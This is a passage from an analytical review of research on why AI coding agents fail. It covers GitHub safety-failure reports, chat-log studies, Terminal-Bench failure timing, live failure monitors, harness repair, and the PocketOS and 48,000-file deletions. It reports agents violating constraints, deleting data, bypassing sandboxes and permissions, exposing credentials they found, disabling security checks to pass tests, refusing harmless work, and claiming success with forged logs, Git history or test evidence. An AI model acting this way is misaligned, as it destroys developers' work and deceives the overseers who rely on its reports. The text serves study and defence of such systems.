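Meanwhile, constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports came to make up a larger share of episodes, and wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty code a smaller one. Because the total fell, this doesn't mean that agents now break more rules. The growth in the share of constraint violations holds up when editors and the command line are analyzed separately. The growth for inaccurate self-reports isn't statistically significant in either one alone, so it may partly reflect the move to the command line. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code because tests can measure it, while obedience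 to a developer's constraints is harder to score. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Failures also cluster by project. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 52 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent after a session without one. Some projects are harder and some developers complain more, so one bad session may not cause the next. Execution errors were the most persistent, recurring in the next session at about four times the expected rate. Typically, the agent joins commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell doesn't accept. A team can fix that kind of error once in the setup instead of correcting the agent every day.

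### 547 safety failures on GitHub

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines failures serious enough for users to report. The study collected 16,586 GitHub issues, which are public bug reports and requests, from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates by majority vote, and human annotators confirmed 547 as safety failures. A safety failure here means unintended harm during ordinary use, without an attacker.

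The researchers removed functional bugs that had no operational impact, so the sample probably contains few harmless failures. They also left out six agent frameworks because most of their issues concerned the surrounding tools rather than the model, which makes the sample a poor guide to harness failures. Much of what remains is reports about a few popular tools, particularly Claude Code.

The resulting taxonomy has 33 risk types in seven dimensions. The table lists the most common types in six of them, with the number of incidents for each. The seventh dimension covers matters such as copyright violation, which accounted for one incident. Annotators could give an incident several labels.

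| Dimension | Commonest risk types |
|---|---|
| Behavioral alignment | Constraint violation (221); explanations that contradict the code (34); hiding an error instead of fixing it (13) |
| System safety | Destructive operations (134); environment corruption (24); resource exhaustion (14) |
| Security and privacy | Authorization bypass (100); leaked secrets (44); insecure code (41) |
| Functional integrity | Contextual forgetting (89); invented functions (10); misused functions (9) |
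| Trust and transparency | Deception (86); fabrication (53); false assurance (50) |
| Maintainability | Architectural degradation (25); implementation degradation (7) |

A destructive operation is an irreversible command that deletes data, code or system files without permission. An authorization bypass gets around an access control, a list of forbidden actions or a sandbox boundary. In one report, an agent used relative paths to leave its permitted directory and edit files in a separate repository. The hundred reports in this category show that a boundary in the harness can fail if it is poorly implemented.

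The transparency labels describe what the agent wrote, not what it intended. "Deception" means the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it did, and "fabrication" means it also forged the evidence, such as a test log.

Academic researchers have paid little attention to the risks that users report most. Al Hasan and Biswas also reviewed 185 papers on the safety of code-writing models. Ten of the papers dealt with copyright, but only two dealt with constraint violations, and none with destructive operations or authorization bypass.

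### How severe the reported failures were

The annotators graded every incident on a five-point scale that combines the damage with the effort needed to repair it.

| Level | Meaning | Example | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | Deleting more than 3,000 lines of working code | 150 |
| 4, high | Severe harm, recoverable with extensive manual work | Forging a Git history to conceal errors | 176 |
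| 3, medium | Silent degradation | Disabling security logic to get past failing tests | 221 for levels 1 to 3 together |
| 2, low | Harder maintenance | Unjustified refactoring | |
| 1, negligible | Trivial matters of style | | |

The top two levels contain 326 incidents, or 60 percent. Some of them are not really "irreversible", since a developer with a recent commit can easily restore deleted code.

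In another incident rated critical, the harm built up slowly. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte development dataset, and it chose an enterprise database costing $375 a month. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached about $2,400 instead of about $30. A spending limit would have prevented this, but an alert after the first month would also have avoided most of the loss. Monitoring after the fact works much better against gradual harm like this than against a deletion.

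System degradation was reported in 411 incidents, data loss in 170, security breaches in 101, financial loss in 48, lost features in 18, and legal or compliance risk in 11. These counts overlap because an incident can have more than one consequence.

### Tasks and contributing factors

Bug fixing and setup or configuration account for more than 65 percent of the incidents, compared with 8.4 percent for documentation and 3.2 percent for optimization. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk grows with an agent's power to change its environment. The counts alone can't establish this, because developers probably ask for bug fixes far more often than for optimization. They caution in their limitations section against reading these figures as the risk of each task.

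Severity within each task is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how often developers request each task, although it still depends on which failures they report. Annotators rated 65.1 percent of the bug-fixing incidents and 68.4 percent of the setup incidents high or critical, compared with less than half for documentation and optimization.

A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service only by adding new code. By the developer's account, the agent edited an existing configuration file and the system failed to start. The agent then claimed to have reverted the edit when it hadn't. It also added a library without checking that the hosting platform supported it, which crashed the service and forced an emergency rollback. A write block on existing files would have stopped the configuration edit, but not necessarily the incompatible library.

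The annotators also coded the factors that contributed to each incident:

- failing to give the user's instruction priority (244 incidents)
- treating security-critical files like any others (141)
- inventing facts about the system (136)
- misconfiguring tools or interfaces (134)
- satisfying a proxy, such as a build that compiles, instead of solving the problem (122)
- failing to retrieve relevant context (105)
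- refusing or obstructing harmless work (15)

In the clearest report of an agent overlooking security, an endpoint kept returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's machine for credentials, found them in a settings file and put them into a command, which exposed them in an outside service's logs. In a case of lost context, an agent relied on an eight-day-old project file, concluded that the login system was broken, and proposed replacing working code.

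These factors are hypotheses about causes. Issue reports rarely include the agent's trajectory, and some of the evidence is an agent's apology. After one crash, an agent wrote that it had tried to blame the user instead of admitting its mistake. A model can write a fluent confession that doesn't describe what led to the error. The paper also attributes dropped instructions to the model's attention mechanism, which nobody can observe in a bug report.

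The trend over time is equally hard to interpret. Monthly risk labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July and stayed near or above that level, but that may be because more people started using the tools. Labels for contextual forgetting fell from 22 in September to 7 in December, while the total remained high. Models with longer context windows may explain the decline, but the reports don't consistently record which model was in use.

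### Why the two studies disagree about severity

The 90.50 percent and the 60 percent are shares of very different collections. Objecting in a chat takes one sentence, so the logs contain many small complaints. Filing an issue takes time, and people are more likely to do it when they have lost something. Al Hasan and Biswas then removed most of the harmless reports, as their question required. The 326 severe incidents are 2 percent of all 16,586 issues.

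Selective reporting alone can produce a gap this large. Suppose 1 percent of all failures are serious, and that users report half of the serious ones but only one in 300 of the rest. Out of 100,000 failures, they would report 500 serious ones and 330 others. Serious failures would then make up about 60 percent of the reports, though they are only 1 percent of all failures.

The logs may, however, underrepresent destructive failures. If an agent deletes a database, the developer may close the chat and look for a backup, leaving no further message to analyse. Many of the logs were also stored in the project folder and became public when the developer committed them, so an agent that wiped the folder could have erased its own log.

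The severity scales also differ. Al Hasan and Biswas give a forged Git history as an example of high severity. Under Tang and colleagues' definitions, a false account of the project's history counts only as lost effort and trust unless the agent also changed the project. Similarly, if a developer spent an afternoon manually repairing a change that could have been undone quickly, the damage could count as high severity in the bug reports but as easily reversible in the logs.

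Constraint violations were found in 38 percent of the episodes and 40 percent of the incidents. This agreement is more reassuring because the two collections have such different biases. But both draw heavily on Claude Code, so the agreement is weaker evidence about other agents.

### The missing denominator

A team deciding whether to block a command needs to know how often that command causes serious harm. For deletions, the calculation would be

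$$\text{rate of serious harm} = \frac{\text{deletions that caused serious harm}}{\text{all deletions the agents ran}}$$

Neither study gives this rate. Nobody knows how many sessions or commands the bug reports came from, so they can't be turned into a rate. Tang and colleagues found 11 hard-to-reverse episodes in 20,574 sessions, or about one in 1,870, but this counts only the harm that developers mentioned, in sessions they were willing to publish. It also averages over agents with very different permissions, so it shouldn't be applied to both an agent confined to a test folder and one with a key to the production database.

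Even the number of complaints depends on how a complaint is defined. Tang and colleagues found about five breakdowns per hundred user messages across all their command-line sessions. Most of those sessions come from the SWE-chat dataset. SWE-chat reports that users pushed back in 41 percent of turns. The figures don't contradict each other, because Tang and colleagues required quoted evidence of each breakdown and could group several objections into one.

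Researchers could get better data from SWE-chat, which records more than 355,000 tool calls in about 6,000 sessions. They could count every deletion or deployment, but they would then have to judge a random sample of those actions, including ones that nobody complained about. Even a tiny rate of destructive actions would matter. At SWE-chat's average of 59 calls per session, a company's agents would make about 59,000 calls a day if it ran 1,000 daily sessions. If one call in a million destroyed something important, that would happen about every 17 days.

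### Two deletions in the news

News stories are an even more selective source, but they show what the rare cases look like. The nine-second database deletion that Wang and colleagues classified happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its volume-level backups with a single call to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* (2026), Crane said the agent had run into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used a token it had found, and PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed such deletions.

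The account of events comes from Crane and relies partly on an explanation the agent wrote afterwards, so The Verge advises caution. The Verge also reports that PocketOS eventually got its data back, which many retellings omit. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident database's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), mentions "significant data loss" but no recovery. *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a digest from the aggregator Particle.news, adds that Railway reported the recovery and introduced a delay before deletions take effect.

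People disagree about who was responsible. In his post, Crane blames Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and an industry that he thinks markets safety faster than it delivers it. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes how people online largely blamed Crane instead.

The evidence for the second case is weaker. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim appeared in a Reddit post that is no longer available. The other reports repeat the developer's account or TechRadar's coverage, so they don't independently confirm the claim.

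InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), whose title means "I broke something", relays that the developer had asked for repairs on a copy of the files, with the originals left alone. Ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. While cleaning up, the agent allegedly followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete. It then told the developer what it had done. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the project's Git history was unrecoverable and that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

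*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, an article on the French site Developpez, attributes the deletion to a cleanup script the agent had written. If so, a hook that checked only the command would have detected a script being run to clear a test folder, which was part of the agent's job.

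## When does a failing run go wrong, and can it be noticed in time?

Complaints and bug reports show when a person noticed a failure, which can be long after the agent made the mistake that caused it. If that delay is usually long, a monitor that waits for visible signs of trouble will mostly find runs that can no longer be saved. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay by going through failed runs step by step.

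The runs came from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 240 command-line tasks. An agent passes a task only if the final state of the environment satisfies a set of tests, regardless of how the agent reached it. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were run in three harnesses (OpenHands, MiniSWE and Terminus2). The researchers kept the 89 tasks with runs from all 21 combinations of model and harness. This left 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failed run, and two people then read the run, checked the evidence and decided every label.

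### Three times in a failed run

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run:

- The *decisive error*, $t_{\text{err}}$, is the error that determined the eventual failure. It may not be the first error in the run.
- *Lock-in*, $t_{\text{lock}}$, is the point after which the annotators saw no successful recovery.
- The *first visible sign*, $t_{\text{obs}}$, is the first outward evidence of the error, such as an error message. Some runs never produce one.

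Two intervals follow from these times:

$$\text{fix window} = t_{\text{lock}} - t_{\text{err}} \qquad\qquad \text{observability lag} = t_{\text{obs}} - t_{\text{lock}}$$

The fix window is the time the agent has to correct the error. The observability lag is the time from lock-in to the first visible sign of failure, and it is negative if the sign appears before lock-in.

The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12 and the median first sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the typical agent made its decisive error about a quarter of the way through and then kept working for another twenty steps.

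The median fix window, the gap between a run's decisive error and its lock-in, was only one step, although the median error came at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12. These figures are consistent because the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians. For example, if three runs have decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 12 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 12 respectively, the medians are also 7 and 12, but the windows are 10, 1 and 0 steps, with a median of 1.

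The one-step figure is the better guide to how quickly a monitor must work, though the window for recovery varies widely. About 39 percent of decisive errors left no window, so only a check before the action could have helped. Another 44 percent left at least three steps, and a fifth of the failed runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

### A directory change that went nowhere

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing Git repository. At step 2, it ran a command meant to find the repository and change to its directory. The command printed nothing. The agent's decisive error was to take this to mean that it was inside the repository, when it was still in its starting directory.

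At step 6, the agent tried to set up a Git branch, again saw no output, and began building the site in the wrong place. The annotators marked this step as lock-in. For the next 16 steps, the agent kept writing pages and got no error message. At step 23, it tried to add the finished site to Git and got an error because the directory was not in a repository. The fix window was therefore 4 steps, and the observability lag was 17.

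The command suggests why there was no error message. If the search finds nothing, the next part of the command turns the empty result into a dot, which the shell reads as "the current directory". The shell then stays where it is and reports success. If that happened, a check for failed commands would have missed the error too, but printing the current directory after the move would have exposed it immediately.

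### What caused the decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues sorted the causes into three groups. In an epistemic error, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. In a competence error, the agent lacked the necessary knowledge or skill. In an environment error, something outside the agent blocked the work.

| Group | Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise: acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
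| | Specification neglect: ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Output misreading: misinterpreting a command's output | 4.4% |
| | Ignored signal: continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Premature action: acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap: not knowing the subject, tool or interface | 24.0% |
| | Capability limitation: carrying out a reasonable plan incorrectly | 8.8% |
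| Environment (9.4%) | External blocker | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted on a false premise. The agent had to create a shared directory and tried to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights. The shell couldn't find `sudo`. This meant only that the program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the directory somewhere else. That directory belonged to the administrator account, which suggests that the agent already had the necessary rights.

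Epistemic errors were the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and harness, with shares from 44 to 80 percent. Zhao and colleagues recommend that agents verify critical assumptions before building on them. This is sensible, but they didn't test it, and it would help less with the quarter of failures that came from missing knowledge.

### Why a live monitor missed most failures

The three times are labels assigned in hindsight. To find out whether a monitor could recognise a failure as it happened, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. The test used 2,659 partial runs, cut from 300 failed and 300 successful ones. One version gave the monitor only the task's name with each partial run, and the other added the core requirements.

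When the monitor flagged a run as locked in, it was right 82 percent of the time. But it caught only 18.2 percent of the locked-in runs without the requirements and 28.8 percent with them. It also flagged only 3.7 to 8.7 percent of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero steps.

The benefit of seeing the requirements depended on the kind of error:

| Kind of error | Recall with task name only | Recall with requirements |
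|---|---|---|
| Environment errors | 38% | 42% |
| False premises | 15% | 32% |
| Capability gaps | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirements | 3% | 22% |

Some failures are visible in the agent's behaviour. If a download keeps timing out, a monitor can detect the problem from the error messages without knowing what the download was for. Other failures look like ordinary work. If an agent saves its results as a spreadsheet when the task required a different format, a monitor can detect the mistake only by comparing the file with the specification.

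Benchmark tasks have written requirements, but everyday requests often leave some out, as Tang and colleagues found in chat logs. A monitor can't check a run against those missing requirements.

Early in successful runs, the monitor raised false alarms only 2 to 3 percent of the time. But half of the runs in the test had failed, and the monitor's precision would be lower where failures are rarer. The monitor was also a general-purpose model working from a prompt, so one trained specifically for the task might do better.

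Models have trouble finding where a failed run went wrong, even with the complete record. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The highest accuracy was 26.8 percent on software repair tasks and 32.3 percent on terminal tasks. One reason may be that in 84.1 percent of failed runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

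### Recovering from an error

A run can still succeed after the agent makes an error. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the agent recovered from at least one error in 71 percent of successful runs. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74 and 72 percent), but in 92 percent of the successful runs the agent responded to at least one signal while it could still recover, compared with 37 percent of the failed ones.

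Part of this large difference may come from how it was measured. A successful run never locks in, so the agent presumably has the whole run to respond. In a failed run, a response counts only if it comes before lock-in, which is often one step after the decisive error. The figures therefore don't prove that an agent would succeed if a harness forced it to respond to every warning.

Most agents kept working after lock-in. The table shows what they mainly did.

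| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed attempts took 12. Zhao and colleagues suggest capping the time an agent spends on a repair. A harness can easily count steps, but a cap would also stop some slow repairs that would have worked.

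Fabrication often accompanied other behaviour, so the table understates how common it was. Altogether, 26 percent of failed runs contained a claim of success backed by fake evidence. In 84 percent of these cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it usually hid a failure that had already happened. A team should run the tests itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

Feedback from the environment seems to matter at least as much as the agent's own awareness of its mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' software repair runs, the agent's reasoning overlooked the first mistake 76 percent of the time, but the agent still solved the task in 72 percent of cases. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19 percent of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to the tests and error traces that software projects provide. They treat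 this finding as tentative, and the two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty.

### How reliable are the three times?

Most of the models that Zhao and colleagues studied date from 2025, and none of the 21 combinations passed more than 45 percent of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each solve 81.8 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a later version of the benchmark. The scores aren't directly comparable, but newer models fail less often, and their remaining failures may unfold differently. Zhao and colleagues also left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, which may have removed some of the longest unproductive loops.

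A more basic problem is that "unrecoverable" means only that the annotators saw no recovery. In the website run, the agent could still have moved its finished pages into the repository at step 23. The annotators placed lock-in at step 6 because the agent never corrected its mistake, but a better agent might have saved the run much later than that.

The annotators agreed closely on the three times, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94. But they started from the same model-written draft and could see how the run ended, and both facts may have made their answers more similar. The scheme also assumes that every failed run has a decisive error. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43 percent of failed runs, even though their terminal runs came from the dataset that supplied 71 percent of Zhao and colleagues' runs.

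Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found a way to test such labels. They restored the environment to its state at a given step of a failed run, let the agent continue from there many times, and counted how often it succeeded. This estimates

$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the history of the run up to step $t$, and the agent has only the rest of its original step limit. The decisive step is the one at which $V$ falls most. The point of no return is the step from which the researchers could be statistically confident that the chance of success stayed below 15 percent.

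They did this for 47 failed runs of Qwen3.6-27B on software repair tasks that the model sometimes solved. The decisive step came a median of 28 percent of the way through the run, close to Zhao and colleagues' result. The point of no return came a median of 6 steps later, so there may be more time to step in than the one-step window suggests, although the tasks and definitions differ.

The exact step where a run goes wrong is much less certain. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps instead of dropping at one. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66 percent of the steps that four model judges marked as the first mistake. A human annotator did little better, with no fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested. That sample is small, but it suggests that labels made by reading a run are better evidence that failures start early than of the exact step where they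 start.

Most of the decisive steps were also ordinary actions. About 81 percent were reads, and in 35 of the 47 runs the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit. In one run, a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the code. Before the search, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and after it none did. The search was not dangerous, so a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions would not have stopped it.

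### Predicting failure from the opening steps

Several recent monitors have much better reported results than Zhao and colleagues'. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and published monitors often have AUCs between 0.85 and 0.94.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows why these scores can mislead, using the example of an agent that attempted two tasks ten times each and solved one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the harder task the same high risk score and every attempt at the easier task the same low one. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed run and a successful run, it ranks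 81 correctly and 1 incorrectly, and it ties on the 18 pairs from the same task. With ties counting as half, its AUC is 0.90, even though its scores can't distinguish failed attempts at a task from successful ones.

When the researchers compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in a run. In their simulations, monitors had to score about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the token budget, before stopping runs early was worthwhile. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 147,002 coding runs. After 20,000 tokens, agents had already run a test in 88 percent of the runs in the main dataset, but the AUC within a task was still about 0.50. By 60,000 tokens, when fewer than a quarter of the runs were still going, it had risen to only 0.56.

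Clearer signals tend to arrive late. *Strained Coherence* (2026) looked for a warning sign in the agent's written reasoning across 44 runs. In the failed runs, the first flag came at a median of 84 percent of the way through. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) found that failed runs departed from a successful run of the same task about 20 steps before they ended. This signal comes earlier, but a team attempting a new task has no successful run to compare with.

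Another approach is to read the model's internal activations instead of its text. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that, on non-coding tasks, activations predict failure earlier than behaviour does. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried a simple version on coding runs and got an average AUC of about 0.51 within a task. Across 17 models, they also found that stronger models' failures were harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. If this holds for coding agents generally, Zhao and colleagues' monitor might do worse on current models than it did on those from 2025.

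### What an alarm is worth

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results, from a small trained monitor called FailFast. The monitor reads the task and the most recent steps, and it flags nothing during the first 20 steps because early signals are too noisy. With a threshold meant to stop 5 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, it caught 30.5 percent of Qwen3.6-27B's failing runs. With a threshold meant to stop 25 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, it caught 68.3 percent.

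Task difficulty and run length account for a large part of FailFast's recall, though the agent's behaviour also contributes some. At the same 25 percent threshold, a rule that only counted steps caught 50.9 percent of failing runs, and a version of FailFast without access to the recent steps caught 56.3 percent.

The action taken after an alarm matters just as much. When Wang, Lyu and colleagues restarted the stopped runs from scratch, the overall success rate rose only from 66.6 to 66.8 percent. When they gave the new attempt the old one's edits to use or discard, success rose to 71.8 percent, but token use increased by about 44 percent. The alarms were the same in both cases, which supports the recommendation in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) to judge an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

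Restarting from scratch looks even worse when both attempts share one budget. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed recorded runs under 224 combinations of settings. In 216 of them, letting the original run continue solved more tasks without using more tokens, or the same number with fewer. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) adds that interrupting an agent can derail a run that was going well, and estimates that even perfect failure prediction would raise the success rate by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

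A well-timed restart can still help. Shen and colleagues restarted runs at the point where, by their measurements, a fresh attempt was the better option. Of these, 39 percent succeeded, compared with an estimated 26 percent if the agents had carried on. But they needed hundreds of continuations per run to find that point, which is impractical for any live monitor. Restarting where a model judge had marked the first mistake slightly lowered the expected success rate.

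If a team only needs the task finished, it can avoid the timing problem by running several attempts and choosing among them afterwards. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to do this, and it raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8 to 90.2 percent. This works when each attempt has its own copy of the project, but it doesn't help if an attempt deletes live data.

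## Does the fault lie in the model or in the harness?

Finding the step where a run went wrong doesn't settle whether to change the model or the harness. When GPT-5 built a website in the wrong directory, a more careful model might have checked where it was, and a harness that printed the current directory after every command would have shown it. The record of that one run isn't enough to determine which change would work better.

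### One symptom, several possible faults

Suppose an agent reports that the tests pass when two failed. The model may have misread the output, or the harness may have cut the lines about the failures from a long log or returned the exit status of a different command. Similarly, an agent may stop halfway because the model ended the task early, the harness reached its step limit or the model provider's content filter interrupted it.

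Even a complete trajectory may not show whether the model or the harness was at fault, because it records what happened during the run but not the code that caused it. For example, a reader can see that a log was short but not which setting shortened it.

The best fix for a failure is also not always in the component that caused it. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) describes two agents that used the SWE-agent harness to attempt the same one-line fix. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent made one clean edit and solved the task. With GPT-4, it took almost the same number of actions, produced 28 syntax errors and failed. The model is the obvious explanation, since the harness was nominally the same. But a harness that rejected any edit with a syntax error might have helped GPT-4.

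### What has to stay fixed

To separate the two influences, researchers can run one model in two harnesses, and then two models in one harness, on the same tasks. If $S(m,h)$ is the share of tasks that model $m$ solves in harness $h$, then

$$\text{harness effect for model } m = S(m,h_2) - S(m,h_1)$$

$$\text{model effect in harness } h = S(m_2,h) - S(m_1,h)$$

Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects. Four of those agents form a complete comparison.

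| | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Harness effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.0% | +19.4 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.6% | 70.4% | +3.8 points |
| Model effect | +33.0 points | +17.4 points | |

A team that replaced both the older model and SWE-agent would gain 36.8 points. Changing the harness would account for 19.4 of those points, more than half, if the team did it first, but only 3.8, about a tenth, if it changed the model first. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the better harness helped the weaker model much more than the stronger one. The share of failures due to the harness therefore depends on the model and on which other harness it is compared with.

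Zhao and colleagues tested 21 pairs of model and harness, which passed between 19 and 45 percent of their tasks. That range alone doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the harness.

Comparisons of successful and failed runs also have to hold the task fixed, because agents take more steps on hard tasks and fail them more often. For all 19 agents on SWE-bench, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14 to 112 percent. But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were slightly longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. Task difficulty, rather than floundering by the agents, probably explains much of the first pattern.

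### Seven places where a harness can be at fault

In *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from failed runs and try to repair the agent's harness. They divide the harness into seven layers, taken from an earlier survey. The table gives a typical flaw and one possible repair for each layer.

| Layer | Typical flaw | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
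| Execution environment | State leaks from one run into another | Restore a clean snapshot before each run |
| Tool interface | A tool's error message doesn't say what to fix | Validate arguments and rewrite the message |
| Context and memory | A summary drops a constraint or an earlier result | Show the task's constraints again |
| Lifecycle | The agent repeats an action that doesn't work, or finishes too early | Limit retries and check before finishing |
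| Observability | The log omits errors or changes of state | Record both for every tool call |
| Verification | A check accepts work that had no effect | Compare the expected state with the actual one |
| Governance | Permissions are too broad for high-impact actions | Narrow the credentials and require approval |

Enforced guardrails appear in several of these layers. A sandbox belongs to the execution environment, an approval prompt belongs to governance, and a check that stops an agent from finishing early belongs to verification or lifecycle.

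The researchers also studied the development history of 30 open-source agents. About 45 percent of some 57,780 issues, code changes and release notes concerned the harness. Flaws in the tool, lifecycle and observability layers appeared in 29 of the 30 projects. This shows that harness flaws are common, but not how often they make a run fail. Developers of an open-source agent can change its harness but usually can't retrain its model, so their records would mostly concern the harness in any case.

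Mehtiyev and Assunção divide failures more broadly, into those that come from the task, the model or the framework (their word for the harness). All seven of Chen and colleagues' layers fall under the framework. None of them covers an agent that misunderstands the code despite having good tools and complete information.

### From a failed run to a patch

Chen and colleagues' system, HarnessFix, uses four agents to organise the trajectory, diagnose the failure, write a repair and test it. In their running example, from a benchmark of simulated apps called AppWorld, an agent had to send a payment request.

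The payment tool's documentation listed an email address as a required field, but the agent left it out, so the request never went through. The harness discarded the error and recorded the call as a success. When the agent tried to finish, the harness's completion check used only that status and allowed the agent to declare the task complete.

HarnessFix first splits the trajectory into steps and records each step's request, response, status and effect on anything outside the agent. This record already shows the contradiction, because the payment call has the status "success" but no effect. HarnessFix then links the steps by the flow of information and of control. Here, the information links show that the email address was lost between the documentation and the request, and the control links show that the false success led to the agent being allowed to finish. Finally, it traces the links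 to the prompt, setting or piece of code responsible.

HarnessFix works backwards from the failed evaluation, collecting every step that might have contributed. It classifies each step by whether it created the problem, passed it on or failed to catch it. In this case it attributes the failure to the lifecycle, verification and observability layers. Because a single failure may be an accident, HarnessFix merges similar diagnoses from different tasks before it changes anything.

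HarnessFix chooses from a fixed list of repair types and writes a specification that lists the files the patch may change, the files it must leave alone (such as the benchmark's answers) and the behaviour it must produce. In this case, the repaired harness must show API errors to the agent and require evidence that the payment request exists before the agent can finish. HarnessFix then tests the patch on separate validation tasks and keeps it only if it reduces the flaw and doesn't break too many tasks that the old harness solved.

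None of this stops the model from leaving out the email address, but the agent is now alerted to the omission while it can still resend the request.

### What the repairs gained

The table shows the share of test tasks that GPT-5 mini solved, averaged over three runs. HarnessFix did not use these tasks to develop its repairs.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Original harness | Prompt changes only | Full repair |
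|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 60 | 43.3% | 50.6% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 57.3% |
| AppWorld | 90 | 36.7% | 37.4% | 43.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified | 34 | 17.6% | 18.6% | 26.5% |

Across five models, the full repair added between 5.9 and 18.4 percentage points, with an average of 11.1. Some of the test sets are small. On Terminal-Bench, the gain was three more tasks out of 34.

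On benchmarks other than GAIA, changing only the prompts produced at most a quarter of the full gain. So most of the improvement there came from changes to how the harness works, such as what it records and when it lets the agent finish.

The evidence that HarnessFix finds the right flaw is less direct. Three annotators labelled 20 failed runs from each benchmark, and HarnessFix picked the same responsible step as they did 85 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent when it read the raw trajectory. But the researchers drew these runs from harness failures, so the result doesn't show how often the model was at fault. Shen and colleagues' replays, described earlier, also suggest caution about any hand-labelled step.

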